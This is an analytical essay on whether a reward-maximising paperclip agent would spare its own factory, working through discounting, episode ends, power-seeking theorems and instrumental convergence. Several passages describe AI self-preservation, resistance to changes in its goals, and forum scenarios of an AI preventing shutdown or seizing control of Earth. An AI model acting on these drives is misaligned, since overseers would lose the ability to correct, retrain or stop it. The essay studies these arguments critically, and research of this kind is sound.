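# Would a reinforcement learning agent hold back from a destructive action that pays well, to protect its own future goals?

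## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the task's designer decides what earns it. Suppose the agent runs a factory that makes one paperclip per step, where a step is one round of acting and observing the result. Each paperclip earns a reward of 1. At any step, the agent could instead melt down the machines and make 50 paperclips from the metal, for an immediate reward of 50. The factory would then be gone, and the agent would never receive another reward.

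Would the agent do it? One argument says that a far-sighted agent would not:

1. The agent cares about future paperclips, and not only about the next few.
2. It foresees that melting the machines will end production.
3. The paperclips it would lose outweigh the 50 it would gain.

Therefore it holds back.

Saying that the agent "cares about" paperclips means that its choices depend on how many paperclips it expects to result, not that it has feelings. If the argument is sound, such an agent needs no safeguard against wrecking the things it depends on, because its own goal already gives it a reason to hold back.

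The conclusion also relies on an assumption missing from the list, that the agent acts on the comparison in premise 3. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, warns that theoretical arguments about self-protection do not establish that any particular trained system has a stable motive to protect itself. The same caution applies to the argument that an agent would protect its factory.

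The agent in these discussions usually makes paperclips. In 2003 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in a post to a mailing list, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used them in a paper on the ethics of advanced AI. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that evaluates the consequences of two actions and always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. In the usual telling, this agent is dangerous because, given enough power, it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or paperclip machinery. In the argument for holding back, the same agent's single-mindedness is a reason for reassurance.

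The economist Joshua Gans makes a related argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In his model, a paperclip-making AI may refrain from letting more powerful capabilities develop, because it would have the same trouble controlling them that people have controlling AI, and could lose the resources it needs for paperclips. This result holds only for certain ways in which AI systems might improve themselves, and under other conditions the model ends in the paperclip catastrophe.

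### Reward, return and foresight

The rule that gives the agent a reward of 1 per paperclip is the reward function. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that plan, writes it as R(s, a, s′), a number that depends on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. A fixed reward function does not change while the agent acts. In the factory, the thousandth paperclip gives the same reward as the first, and melting the machines gives a reward of 50 whenever it happens.

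The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next and so on, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience. At γ = 0.99, a paperclip due in 100 steps counts for about 0.37 of a paperclip today, while at γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. The factory's output, summed over an endless future, gives a return of 100 for the patient agent and 10 for the impatient one. A one-off reward of 50 is therefore worth less than the factory's output to the patient agent, but more to the impatient one. An inequality between the one-off reward and γ gives the point at which the agent's choice changes.

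A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. "Run the line at every step" is a policy, and so is "melt the machines at once". The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, given the policy it follows. A running factory gives a reward of 1 per step, so at γ = 0.99 it has a value of 100 under the first policy. A melted factory has a value of 0 under any policy. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a state can bring a low immediate reward and still have a high value because of what usually comes after it, as the running factory does. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about values, and we cannot judge it by the size of the immediate reward alone. The textbook also gives an example of an agent weighing its task against its own upkeep, in which a cleaning robot decides whether to enter another room in search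 of trash or head back to its battery charger.

Many tasks run in episodes, which end after a set number of steps, and no reward counts after that. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022), for example, covers only tasks of this type, where the agent maximises its expected total return over runs with a finite time limit. If the factory's episode lasts 200 steps and there is no discounting, the best policy is to make paperclips for 199 steps and melt the machines on the last one, for a total reward of 249. The agent values later rewards as much as immediate ones, but it still destroys the factory because no reward after step 200 counts.

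Premise 2 concerns foresight, and agents acquire it, or something like it, in different ways. A planner has a model of the world that predicts the next state and reward for each action it might take. It can simulate melting the machines, find that the factory would be gone at the next step, and reject the plan without ever lighting the furnace. A model-free learner makes no such predictions. It learns from experience which actions bring reward, so it comes to avoid the furnace only if it has melted machines before, received the reward of 50, gone without reward for the rest of the run, and linked that lack of reward to the melting. If it has never tried the furnace, it can rely only on whatever carries over from similar actions.

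So a model-free learner can learn to hold back without foresight in the ordinary sense. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar point about computing power. A system might seek more of it because it understands that more computing helps it reach its goals, or merely because training reinforced behaviour that happened to come before success. The two systems may behave alike in familiar situations, but they behave differently when a destructive action is new, because only the one that plans has a way to work out what it would lose by taking that action.

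### Final and instrumental goals

Reward and return describe the task the designers set, but philosophers writing about advanced AI more often speak of goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it serves a final one. If paperclips are the factory agent's final goal, working machines, a supply of wire and the agent's own continued operation are all instrumental goals. The agent has reason to protect them exactly as long as doing so yields more paperclips than anything else it could do.

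The argument that nearly every goal brings some instrumental goals with it goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and guarding their utility function, the rule by which a system ranks outcomes. Omohundro's example is a robot that ranks futures by how much chess is played in them. It can't play chess when it is switched off, so it ranks being switched off near the bottom.

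A similar argument applies to goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines someone trying to make the chess robot value checkers as well. The robot resists because the change would lead it to play less chess, which is what it currently values. In an earlier example, from the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a malicious arsonist might give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it now cares about, which is worse by its current goals than if it simply stopped operating.

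Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its present goals, because it is more likely to serve them in the future if it still has them. Bostrom considers this second reason more fundamental for software, because a program that can copy itself or switch bodies may lose little when one copy disappears, provided that something with the same goals carries on.

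Bostrom was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Few people have a drive to file a tax return, but most file one because the consequences of not filing would get in the way of other things they want. The factory agent likewise protects its machines because it calculates that losing them would get in the way of its goals.

An agent that spares its machines because they are worth 100 to it will melt them for something worth 101, so the thesis offers limited comfort. Arbital gives the example of someone who expects a chess program never to sacrifice a pawn because any good player must protect its pawns. The program does protect its pawns in most positions, but it gives one up whenever that leads to checkmate. The same article says that a paperclip maximizer would not necessarily tear apart a working paperclip factory for its materials, at least not until the factory had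 produced all the paperclips it was going to help produce. Bostrom similarly warns that an AI that calculates the decimals of pi might cooperate with people while that brings the most decimals, but would turn on them as soon as it expected more from destroying them.

An agent that has a goal may also not act for it on balance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises this objection to the convergence argument as it applies to AI systems that avoid being shut down. Self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its goals but conflict with others, such as respect for what people prefer. Predicting what the agent will do therefore requires assumptions about all its goals and how much weight it gives each. Premise 1 has the same weakness. An agent may care about future paperclips, foresee their loss, and still melt the machines because it cares more about something else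 that the metal can buy.

### Three kinds of destructive action

A destructive action damages the agent, the things it depends on, or its ability to pursue its present goal. The argument for holding back is stronger for some of these kinds of damage than for others.

Some actions would destroy the agent itself. If its program runs on a computer inside the production line, that computer goes into the furnace with everything else. An agent that counts only the rewards it collects itself then loses all of them, but one that cares about paperclips no matter who makes them may lose very little if an identical factory next door can take over the orders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues more generally that staying in operation has instrumental value only when it leads to better results than stopping. It may not, for example, when the task is complete or another system can do the work.

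Other actions leave the agent running but damage its supplies or delay its goal. Suppose the agent spares the machines but melts down the truck that delivers the wire. It gets 50 paperclips, and the line stands idle for 30 steps, counting the present one, until a new truck arrives. At γ = 0.99, the idle steps lower its discounted reward by about 26, which is less than the 50 it gains, so the agent that would have refused to melt the factory is better off melting the truck. Whether such an action is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how long the damage lasts and, where people supply the wire, on how long the agent will go on needing them.

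The remaining actions change the agent's goals. Imagine that the agent gets the reward of 50 for accepting a software update, after which it makes staples and receives a reward of 1 for each. The machines keep running and rewards arrive at the old rate, so the agent gains 50 and loses no other reward, but it will make no more paperclips. The argument for holding back therefore also has to assume that the agent judges the update by its current goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both reason that way. Gallow partly supports them in *Instrumental Divergence*, finding that even when an agent's desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality produces a bias towards preserving them. Southan, Ward and Semler argue instead, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

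### The questions to settle

Someone judging whether the argument holds for a particular agent can take the questions below in order. The first ones can be worked out on paper, but the later ones need evidence about the agent and its surroundings.

1. Does destroying pay more than holding back, given the one-off reward, the discount factor and the length of the episode? This tests premise 3. If destroying pays more, far-sightedness becomes a reason to destroy.
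2. What does the reward function rule out? A penalty for wrecking the factory changes the sum in premise 3, whereas a rule that merely stays fixed may leave the furnace as attractive as ever.
3. What does the trained agent pursue, and what can it foresee? These are premises 1 and 2. The reward function alone does not answer them, because training may produce an agent that pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.
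4. Would the action change the agent's goals? If so, premise 1 needs the extra assumption that the agent goes by its present goals when it chooses.
5. What do agents do in tests when they can damage their own supplies? Here the evidence bears directly on the conclusion, including the unstated step from comparing outcomes to acting on the comparison.
6. How long will the agent need its suppliers? This returns to premise 3, since a loss that outweighs the gain today may no longer do so once the agent can make its own wire.

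## Work out whether destroying pays more than holding back

Premise 3 is that the paperclips the agent would lose outweigh the 50 it would gain. To check this for a given agent, we need four numbers: the reward per step from an undamaged factory (r), the one-off reward for destroying it (B), the number of steps until production resumes (m), and the discount factor (γ).

An agent that holds back collects r at every step without end, and the sum r + γr + γ²r + … comes to r/(1−γ). An agent that destroys the factory collects B at once and then nothing until step m, counting the present step as step 0. From step m it collects r per step again. That is the same endless run of rewards starting m steps late, so it counts for γᵐ times as much:

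holding back = r/(1−γ)

destroying = B + γᵐr/(1−γ)

Destroying therefore pays more when

B > r(1−γᵐ)/(1−γ)

The right-hand side is the discounted value of the production the agent misses. If the factory never reopens, γᵐ shrinks to zero and the threshold becomes r/(1−γ). At one paperclip per step, B has to exceed these amounts before destroying pays:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
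| Factory never reopens | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Factory reopens at step 50 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 48.8 |

The furnace gives a reward of 50. If the factory never reopens, the threshold is 50 at γ = 0.98, so the agent melts the factory at lower discount factors and holds back at higher ones. If the factory reopens at step 50, the agent melts it at every discount factor below 1, because the 50 missed paperclips are worth less than 50 after discounting. A high discount factor therefore protects the factory only if melting it would lose the agent more than 50 paperclips.

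The agent at γ = 0.9 gives so little weight to anything after step 50 that whether the factory reopens makes almost no difference to it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry no more than some small fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 5%, the horizon is 29 steps at γ = 0.9, 299 at γ = 0.99 and 2,995 at γ = 0.999. Damage counts for less the later it comes, and hardly at all beyond the horizon.

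### When the agent can build something better

So far the agent has recovered, at best, the factory it had. Now drop the reward of 50 and let the agent use the metal to build a better factory, which makes R paperclips per step from step m onwards. Destroying is then worth γᵐR/(1−γ), and it pays when

γᵐR > r

If replacing the factory stops production for 50 steps, the new factory has to make 194 times as many paperclips as the old one before an agent with γ = 0.9 will make the switch. At γ = 0.99 it has to make only 1.65 times as many. At γ = 0.999, the most patient agent would refuse 900 paperclips to wreck the factory for good, but it will tear the factory down for a replacement that makes just over 5% more.

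We can also fix the improvement and calculate how long a gap the agent will accept. For a factory that is 10% better, the agent won't accept even one idle step at γ = 0.9, but it accepts 9 at γ = 0.99 and 95 at γ = 0.999. A more patient agent gives more weight to a lasting loss but is less deterred by delay, which is most of what rebuilding involves.

If the agent gets both the one-off reward and the new factory, destroying pays when B(1−γ) + γᵐR > r. At γ = 0.99, with a reward of 50 and a 50-step gap, destroying pays even if the new factory is up to 17% worse than the original. So to establish premise 3, we have to know both that the agent is far-sighted and that it has no better use for what it would destroy.

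### Risk, and the option of testing first

These calculations assume that the agent knows what will happen. A risk of ruin usually strengthens the case for holding back, especially for patient agents. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which one action safely pays 1 per step and another pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything each time. If each step is weighted half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

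In the factory, the risky action might be running the line at double speed. Each step at that speed has some chance of breaking the line permanently, and the step on which it breaks produces no paperclips. At γ = 0.9, the agent accepts a breakdown risk of up to about 9% per step. The limit falls to about 1% at γ = 0.99 and to 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

An agent that can find out more before it acts has a third option, which is to test first. Suppose a new factory has a 0.8 probability of making 3 paperclips per step, starting at once, and a 0.2 probability of leaving the agent with nothing forever. A 50-step test shows which will happen, and the old factory keeps running during the test. If the test shows that the new factory would leave it with nothing, the agent keeps the old one.

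| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never destroy | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Destroy now | 24 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Test first | 10.1 | 197 | 2,522 |

If the agent waits 50 steps to test the new factory, it gives up an average of 1.4 paperclips per step, because the old factory makes 1 per step and the new one is expected to make 2.4. But if the new factory turns out not to work, which happens one time in five, the agent still has the old one. At γ = 0.99, the discounted loss from waiting is about 55 paperclips and the gain from keeping the old factory as a fallback is about 12, so the agent destroys it now. At γ = 0.999, the loss is about 68 and the gain is about 190, so the agent tests first. Four times in five, the test succeeds and the agent then destroys the old factory.

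### Would an advanced AI be cautious?

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a forum post, applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. It responds to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, including ones people care about. The writer argues that this is likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. A paperclip maximizer might be wrong about physics, or a hostile intelligence might notice the energy its plan gives off, so the maximizer would gather knowledge first, prefer states it can reverse, and make paperclips only from resources it is sure it can spare. The writer also thinks a larger discount factor makes caution more likely.

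In the testing example, the post is right about the agent at γ = 0.999 but not the one at γ = 0.99, which would rather risk the factory than wait 50 steps. Patience also stops making the agent more cautious when there is little left to learn. Once the agent knows that it can build a better factory, more patience makes it more willing to tear down the old one.

The caution is also temporary. Even if the new factory had only a 20% chance of working, the agent at γ = 0.99 would do better to test whether it works (about 124) than to leave the old factory alone for good (100), and it would melt the old one if the test went well. The post's writer also expects the AI to turn everything into paperclips "eventually", and doubts that caution makes human survival any more likely, since an AI could store human DNA and treat killing everyone as reversible.

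Several objections in the comments concern what the AI does while it is being careful. One commenter pointed out that building a better telescope might take much of the Earth's resources, and that the AI would want to make sure nobody could shut it down before it finished looking. The arithmetic seems right to me.

If the test forces the line to stand idle for 50 steps, the agent at γ = 0.999 still values testing at 2,473, more than the 2,400 from acting at once. If the test instead uses up a neighbour's factory, the agent's sum doesn't include the loss. Another commenter worried that a knowledge-seeking AI might experiment on people. A third argued that a strong enough AI could gain unbreakable control of the Earth without killing anyone, then take its time deciding whether killing people would be a mistake.

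Competition also weakens the case for waiting. One commenter expected a "hyperdesperate" AI to defeat cautious ones. Suppose a rival has a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently taking the factory at each step of the test, and acting immediately removes that risk. At γ = 0.999, this risk alone cancels the advantage of testing, and any greater risk makes it better to act immediately.

The most direct criticism was that the post never shows why caution would be optimal, or whether the search for information would itself push things to extremes. The writer replied that some states close off most others, so an agent does better to build a model of the world from a few safe trials than to try things out directly, but admitted that parts of this were "handwavy". Gallow gives some support by arguing that even with randomly chosen desires, instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less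 to chance and keep more options open later. But this bias can be outweighed, as it is for the agent at γ = 0.99.

### What testing cannot settle

The testing example assumes that a harmless test exists, but the only way to test some actions is to take them. Cohen and colleagues consider agents guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any sequence of actions might turn out to bring the highest reward for ever. They prove that the agent eventually tries something that destroys it, unless it has already lost the ability to do so. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward for ever.

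An agent that maximises its expected return may stop exploring instead. In one of their examples, a familiar action pays 0.5 per step, while an untried one pays 1 per step from some unknown date onwards, or never. The agent initially gives "never" a probability of one half. At γ = 0.9, with returns scaled so that the maximum is 1, trying the new action once at the start raises the agent's expected return from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, any further attempt is worth at most about 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 it gets from the familiar action, so it does better to stop. An agent like this might leave the furnace alone permanently, but only because of its particular beliefs about the furnace.

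Those beliefs can also drift towards recklessness. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. They prove that its estimate of the chance of dying on the course it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. The agent never observes its own death, so everything it observes fits a safe world at least as well as a dangerous one. If the factory agent is unsure whether double speed carries a 1% risk of breakdown per step or none, 100 steps without a breakdown cut the odds of the 1% risk to 37% of what they were. But an agent that has always kept away from a cliff learns nothing about whether jumping would kill it, and can go on believing that it would.

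Caution can also come from risk aversion, which is separate from patience and ignorance. The agents above are indifferent between a sure 100 paperclips and a one-in-two chance of 200, while a risk-averse agent prefers the sure 100. If the agent at γ = 0.99 maximises the expected value of log(1 + return), never destroying scores 4.62, destroying now scores 4.57 and testing first scores 5.25. The agent no longer melts the factory straight away, but it still does so after a good test.

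Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, arguing that a risk-averse AI with the wrong goals would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. Shulman argues in a conference abstract that an AI unsure of winning a conflict would, with few exceptions, be risk-averse about resources even without such training. Both arguments depend on rebellion being risky, so they weaken as the AI's chance of success rises.

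### The end of an episode

If the episode ends before the factory would reopen, the agent loses only the reward from the remaining steps, so the number of those steps replaces m in the threshold. If the agent has a single chance to melt the factory for a reward of 50, then without discounting it does so when fewer than 50 steps remain. At γ = 0.99, it does so when 68 or fewer remain, because discounting reduces the value of later rewards.

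If the furnace is available at every step, the agent can also put off melting the machines. Waiting one step gains a paperclip but reduces the discounted value of the 50 from melting them by 50(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the reduction is 0.5, less than the one paperclip gained, so the agent waits until the last step, just as it would without discounting. At γ = 0.97 the reduction is 1.5, so the agent melts the machines immediately. In a 200-step episode at γ = 0.99, someone who watched only the first 199 steps could mistake the delay for restraint.

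If the episode has a fixed chance of ending at each step, the effect is the same as extra discounting. With a 2% chance per step, an agent at γ = 0.99 behaves as if γ were about 0.97. The reward above which it accepts permanent ruin drops from 100 to about 34, so it takes the destructive action for a reward of 50.

If a task never ends and future rewards aren't discounted, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward at any step t, worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should collect it at some point, but waiting one more step always yields a larger reward, so no step is the best one to choose.

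At the other extreme, one commenter under *AGI is likely to be cautious* suggested never building an agent that cares about the total number of paperclips. Separate agents would cut the wire, fold it and box the paperclips in short sessions, then forget everything. Such an agent gains nothing from a better factory that opens after its session, but it also loses nothing if the factory is ruined, so on its last step it would melt the machines for any reward above 1. To be safe, the scheme therefore has to keep the furnace out of the agent's reach or use a task reward that melting can't earn. Another commenter doubted that developers would keep their systems short-sighted if this made them less capable, and questioned how much valuable work can be divided this way. The first replied that manufacturing, construction and resource gathering can all be divided, and that reliable software already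 clears its memory often.

### The sign of the rewards

The threshold also depends on the reward being zero at every step after the factory is gone. Suppose the designers subtract 2 from the reward at each step for electricity, so that a step with one paperclip now gives −1. At γ = 0.99, holding back is then worth −100. If the subtraction stops when the factory is gone, melting the machines gives 50 − 2 = 48 and then nothing, so the agent melts them. It would do so even without the 50, since −2 is better than −100.

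If the charge continues forever, whatever the agent does, both returns fall by 200. The return from holding back drops from 100 to −100 and the return from melting drops from 50 to −150, so the agent still holds back. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choice, as long as the constant also applies to the steps after destruction.

The better choice can switch to melting the factory even while every reward is still positive. Subtracting 0.51 from the reward at each step for as long as the factory exists lowers the value of running it to 49, slightly less than the 49.49 from melting it. Adding 1 per step instead raises the value of holding back to 200 and of melting to only 51.

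Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that knows its environment. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and show that an agent maximising its return treats death as a state with zero reward for ever. When rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible return, so the agent avoids certain immediate death if some available action has a positive value. If rewards are always negative, it seeks death. The result about avoiding death doesn't cover the furnace, because their model gives no reward for dying. An agent with only positive rewards still melts the factory for a reward of 50 at γ = 0.9.

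They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, leading an AI to destroy itself once it was able to, before it became a threat to people. They also acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that a safe way for it to end itself is hard to design.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability in AIXI's predictions should count as a chance of death. It could instead represent ignorance about what comes next, and a pessimistic agent would then assume the lowest possible reward. This changes nothing if the lowest reward is zero, but in their example of the risky action it is 1. Assigning a reward of 1 to the missing steps raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3, which is above the value of playing safe.

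The same effect appears in working systems. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined methods that train an agent to imitate an expert by rewarding behaviour that a second program can't tell from the expert's. Some versions give only positive rewards, so the agent may circle near the goal to keep collecting them. In a three-state example at γ = 0.99, the agent would go straight to the goal only if the first move earned less than about 2% of what the final move earned, but the method gave it about 63%. Versions with only negative rewards push the agent to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the zero that the software implicitly assigns to the final state.

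*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that expose the problem. In each, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does badly when the rewards are +1 and well when they are −1.

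Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by having the system learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of leaving it at zero. Designers sometimes want the bias, as when they give an agent a reward of −1 per step to make it reach a goal quickly. Applying the threshold to a real agent therefore requires checking what reward its training code assigns to the steps after an episode ends, because zero may be a default that nobody chose.

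## Check what the reward function rules out

A fixed reward function does not rule out any action. An agent that maximises its return adds up the rewards for each course of action and takes the course with the highest total. In the factory at γ = 0.99, running the line forever has a return of 100, melting the machines has a return of 50, and leaving everything idle has a return of 0. The agent spares the machines only because running the line has a higher return than melting them. If the wire ran out for good, running the line would have a return of 0, and the same agent with the same reward function would melt the machines.

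A penalty makes melting less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the designers subtract 1,000 from the reward for melting, which lowers its return to −950. The agent will still melt the machines if every alternative is worse. This would happen if the agent lost 20 per step for as long as the factory stood, because running the line would then return −1,900. Even an infinite penalty fails to rule out melting if every option carries some tiny risk of fire, because every option then has an expected return of minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Designers who want to forbid melting have to take the action away from the agent, for instance by disconnecting the furnace controls.

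The list also includes courses of action that the argument for holding back leaves out. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* warns against treating a paperclip maximizer like a boss whom an employee might persuade to grant a pay rise for the good of the company. Even if there is a good case that sparing the factory would produce more paperclips than melting it, sparing it still has to be compared with the other options on the list.

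### What "a high reward for destruction" can mean

The phrase "an agent that wants paperclips gets a high reward for destruction" can describe three different situations, and the argument that the agent would hold back has a different problem in each.

The destruction may itself produce the paperclips. In the furnace example so far, the reward of 50 consists of 50 paperclips made from the metal, so the reward and the goal agree. Whether the agent holds back depends on premise 3, which is true at γ = 0.99 and false at γ = 0.9. The agent spares the factory in the first case and melts it in the second, but it pursues paperclips just as faithfully in both.

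Alternatively, the reward function may add a bonus. Suppose the designers once needed to clear out old machines, set a bonus of 100 for melting them, and never removed it. Melting still makes 50 paperclips, but its return is now 150. For an agent that maximises this function, the bonus is as much a part of its objective as the paperclips are, and it has no deeper goal of making paperclips that would override the bonus. At γ = 0.99, premise 3 still holds when counted in paperclips, because 100 is more than 50, but it fails when counted in reward, which the agent maximises, because 100 is less than 150.

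Or the designers may have used the bonus in training, but the trained agent may pursue paperclips and give the bonus no weight. This agent compares 100 paperclips with 50 and holds back, although the reward function favours melting. All three premises can be true here, but it would be a mistake to infer the agent's choice from the reward function. The unstated assumption that the agent acts on the comparison also becomes less safe. If the agent melted machines many times in training and collected the bonus each time, it may keep melting them out of habit, even when the comparison favours holding back.

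| Situation (γ = 0.99) | What the agent adds up | Holding back | Melting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting makes 50 paperclips | Paperclips, which are also its reward | 100 | 50 |
| Melting also earns a bonus of 100 | Reward | 100 | 150 |
| Training included the bonus, but the agent pursues paperclips | Paperclips | 100 | 50 |

### What follows from the reward function alone

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Response to Blake Richards* that designers can train a learning algorithm to pursue almost any goal by choosing its loss function, the measure of failure that training reduces. He uses the term broadly, to include reward. With one reward function, the game-playing program AlphaZero learns chess, and with another it would learn suicide chess, in which the aim is the opposite. But designers have no theory for choosing a function that would make an advanced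 AI try to do what they want, or even one that would keep it from trying to exterminate humanity.

A commenter objected that whether a system is dangerous depends much more on its architecture, meaning the way its parts work together, than on its loss function. The commenter claimed to be able to design, for any reward function, an agent that earns a huge reward compared with some baseline and also destroys the world. The commenter also claimed that some architectures would be useful with the right reward function but would never destroy the world, whatever function they received.

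The factory example supports the claim about destructive agents, as long as the return discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent runs the line perfectly for 1,000 steps and then melts it. Even with a penalty of 10,000 for melting, its return at γ = 0.99 is 99.6 out of a possible 100, because a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of a reward today. If rewards stay within fixed limits, delaying the destruction long enough makes its effect on the return as small as one likes. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an agent will hold back, although a perfect score would be good evidence, since an agent can reach 100 here only by never melting the machines. The example shows only that such an agent could exist, and training might never produce one.

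Byrnes agreed that nobody can predict what a reinforcement learning agent will do from its reward function alone, without knowing, for example, whether it is a planner or a model-free learner. Reinforcement learning is "a problem statement, not an algorithm", and very different programs can address the same problem. But Byrnes had asked only about algorithms that learn as the brain does, and once the algorithm is fixed, the reward function matters a great deal. Byrnes also pointed out that architecture and loss functions are hard to separate, since a system with a model of the world and a part that estimates value has a loss function for each.

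Byrnes thought the importance of the claim about safe architectures depended on what "useful" meant. If it meant only slightly useful, the claim was trivial, because a weak enough agent qualifies. If it meant capable of what people hope for from AGI, the commenter was claiming a complete solution to AI safety, and Byrnes wanted to see the details. An agent with no connection to the furnace can't melt the factory, whatever its reward function, until it becomes capable enough to find another way to melt metal.

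### How many reward functions favour survival?

A particular reward function can favour either choice, but most reward functions might favour survival. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model is a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent knows which state it is in, gets its reward from the states it visits, and follows an optimal policy.

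A small version of the factory shows how the counting works. At the start, the agent can melt the machines or run the line. Melting leads to a "melted" state, which leads only to itself. Running leads to a "paperclips" state, where the agent can stay or switch to a "staples" state. From there it can stay or switch back. Now give these three states the rewards 0, 1 and 3 per step, in every possible order:

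| Melted | Paperclips | Staples | Best choice for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Run |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Run |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Run |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Run |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Melt |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Melt |

A patient enough agent runs the line under four of the six orderings, because running it gives the agent two states to choose from and melting the machines gives it one. When the melted state is worth 1, paperclips 0 and staples 3, the agent has to spend a step earning nothing before it reaches the 3, and it does so only if γ is above 1/3. An agent with a lower γ melts the machines in that case, so it chooses each action under three orderings. If the line could make 99 products, and every state had a different reward, a patient enough agent would run it under 99% of the orderings.

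Turner and colleagues count in the same way. They take any reward function, shuffle which state gets which reward, and ask what the best policy is after each shuffle. They prove that, for an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, and for any state it can stay in, at least as many shuffles favour ending up elsewhere as favour staying there. If the agent could stay in two or more other states, the reverse does not hold in general. An agent that enters a shutdown state can only stay there, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

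They also define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in the melted state gets an average of 1/2 per step. An agent in the paperclips state can choose the better of two random numbers, so it averages 2/3. The gap in options is much wider in Pac-Man, where immediate death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

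The theorem is less help with the furnace than it first appears. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future gives no weight to anything that happens only once, so it ignores the 50 paperclips from the metal, which are the only incentive to melt. The case for running also depends on the melted state being a dead end. If the agent survived the melting and could turn the metal into any of ten products, melting would lead to ten states and running to two, and ten orderings out of twelve would favour melting.

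Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because breaking it leaves fewer options. But if the reward function gives the vase no weight, the robot is indifferent to breaking it. An agent is likewise indifferent to harming any supplier that its reward doesn't depend on.

According to the paper, learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, but its main conclusions should still hold. It also notes that designers usually try to write a good reward function, so some orderings are much more likely than others.

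Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to how the theorem counts states. The paper replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. If this prediction is sound, designers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If instead a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. In the small factory, when five arrangements of the scrap metal replace "melted", the share of orderings that favour running drops from four in six to two in seven, but it is hard to believe that this change makes the agent more inclined to choose the furnace.

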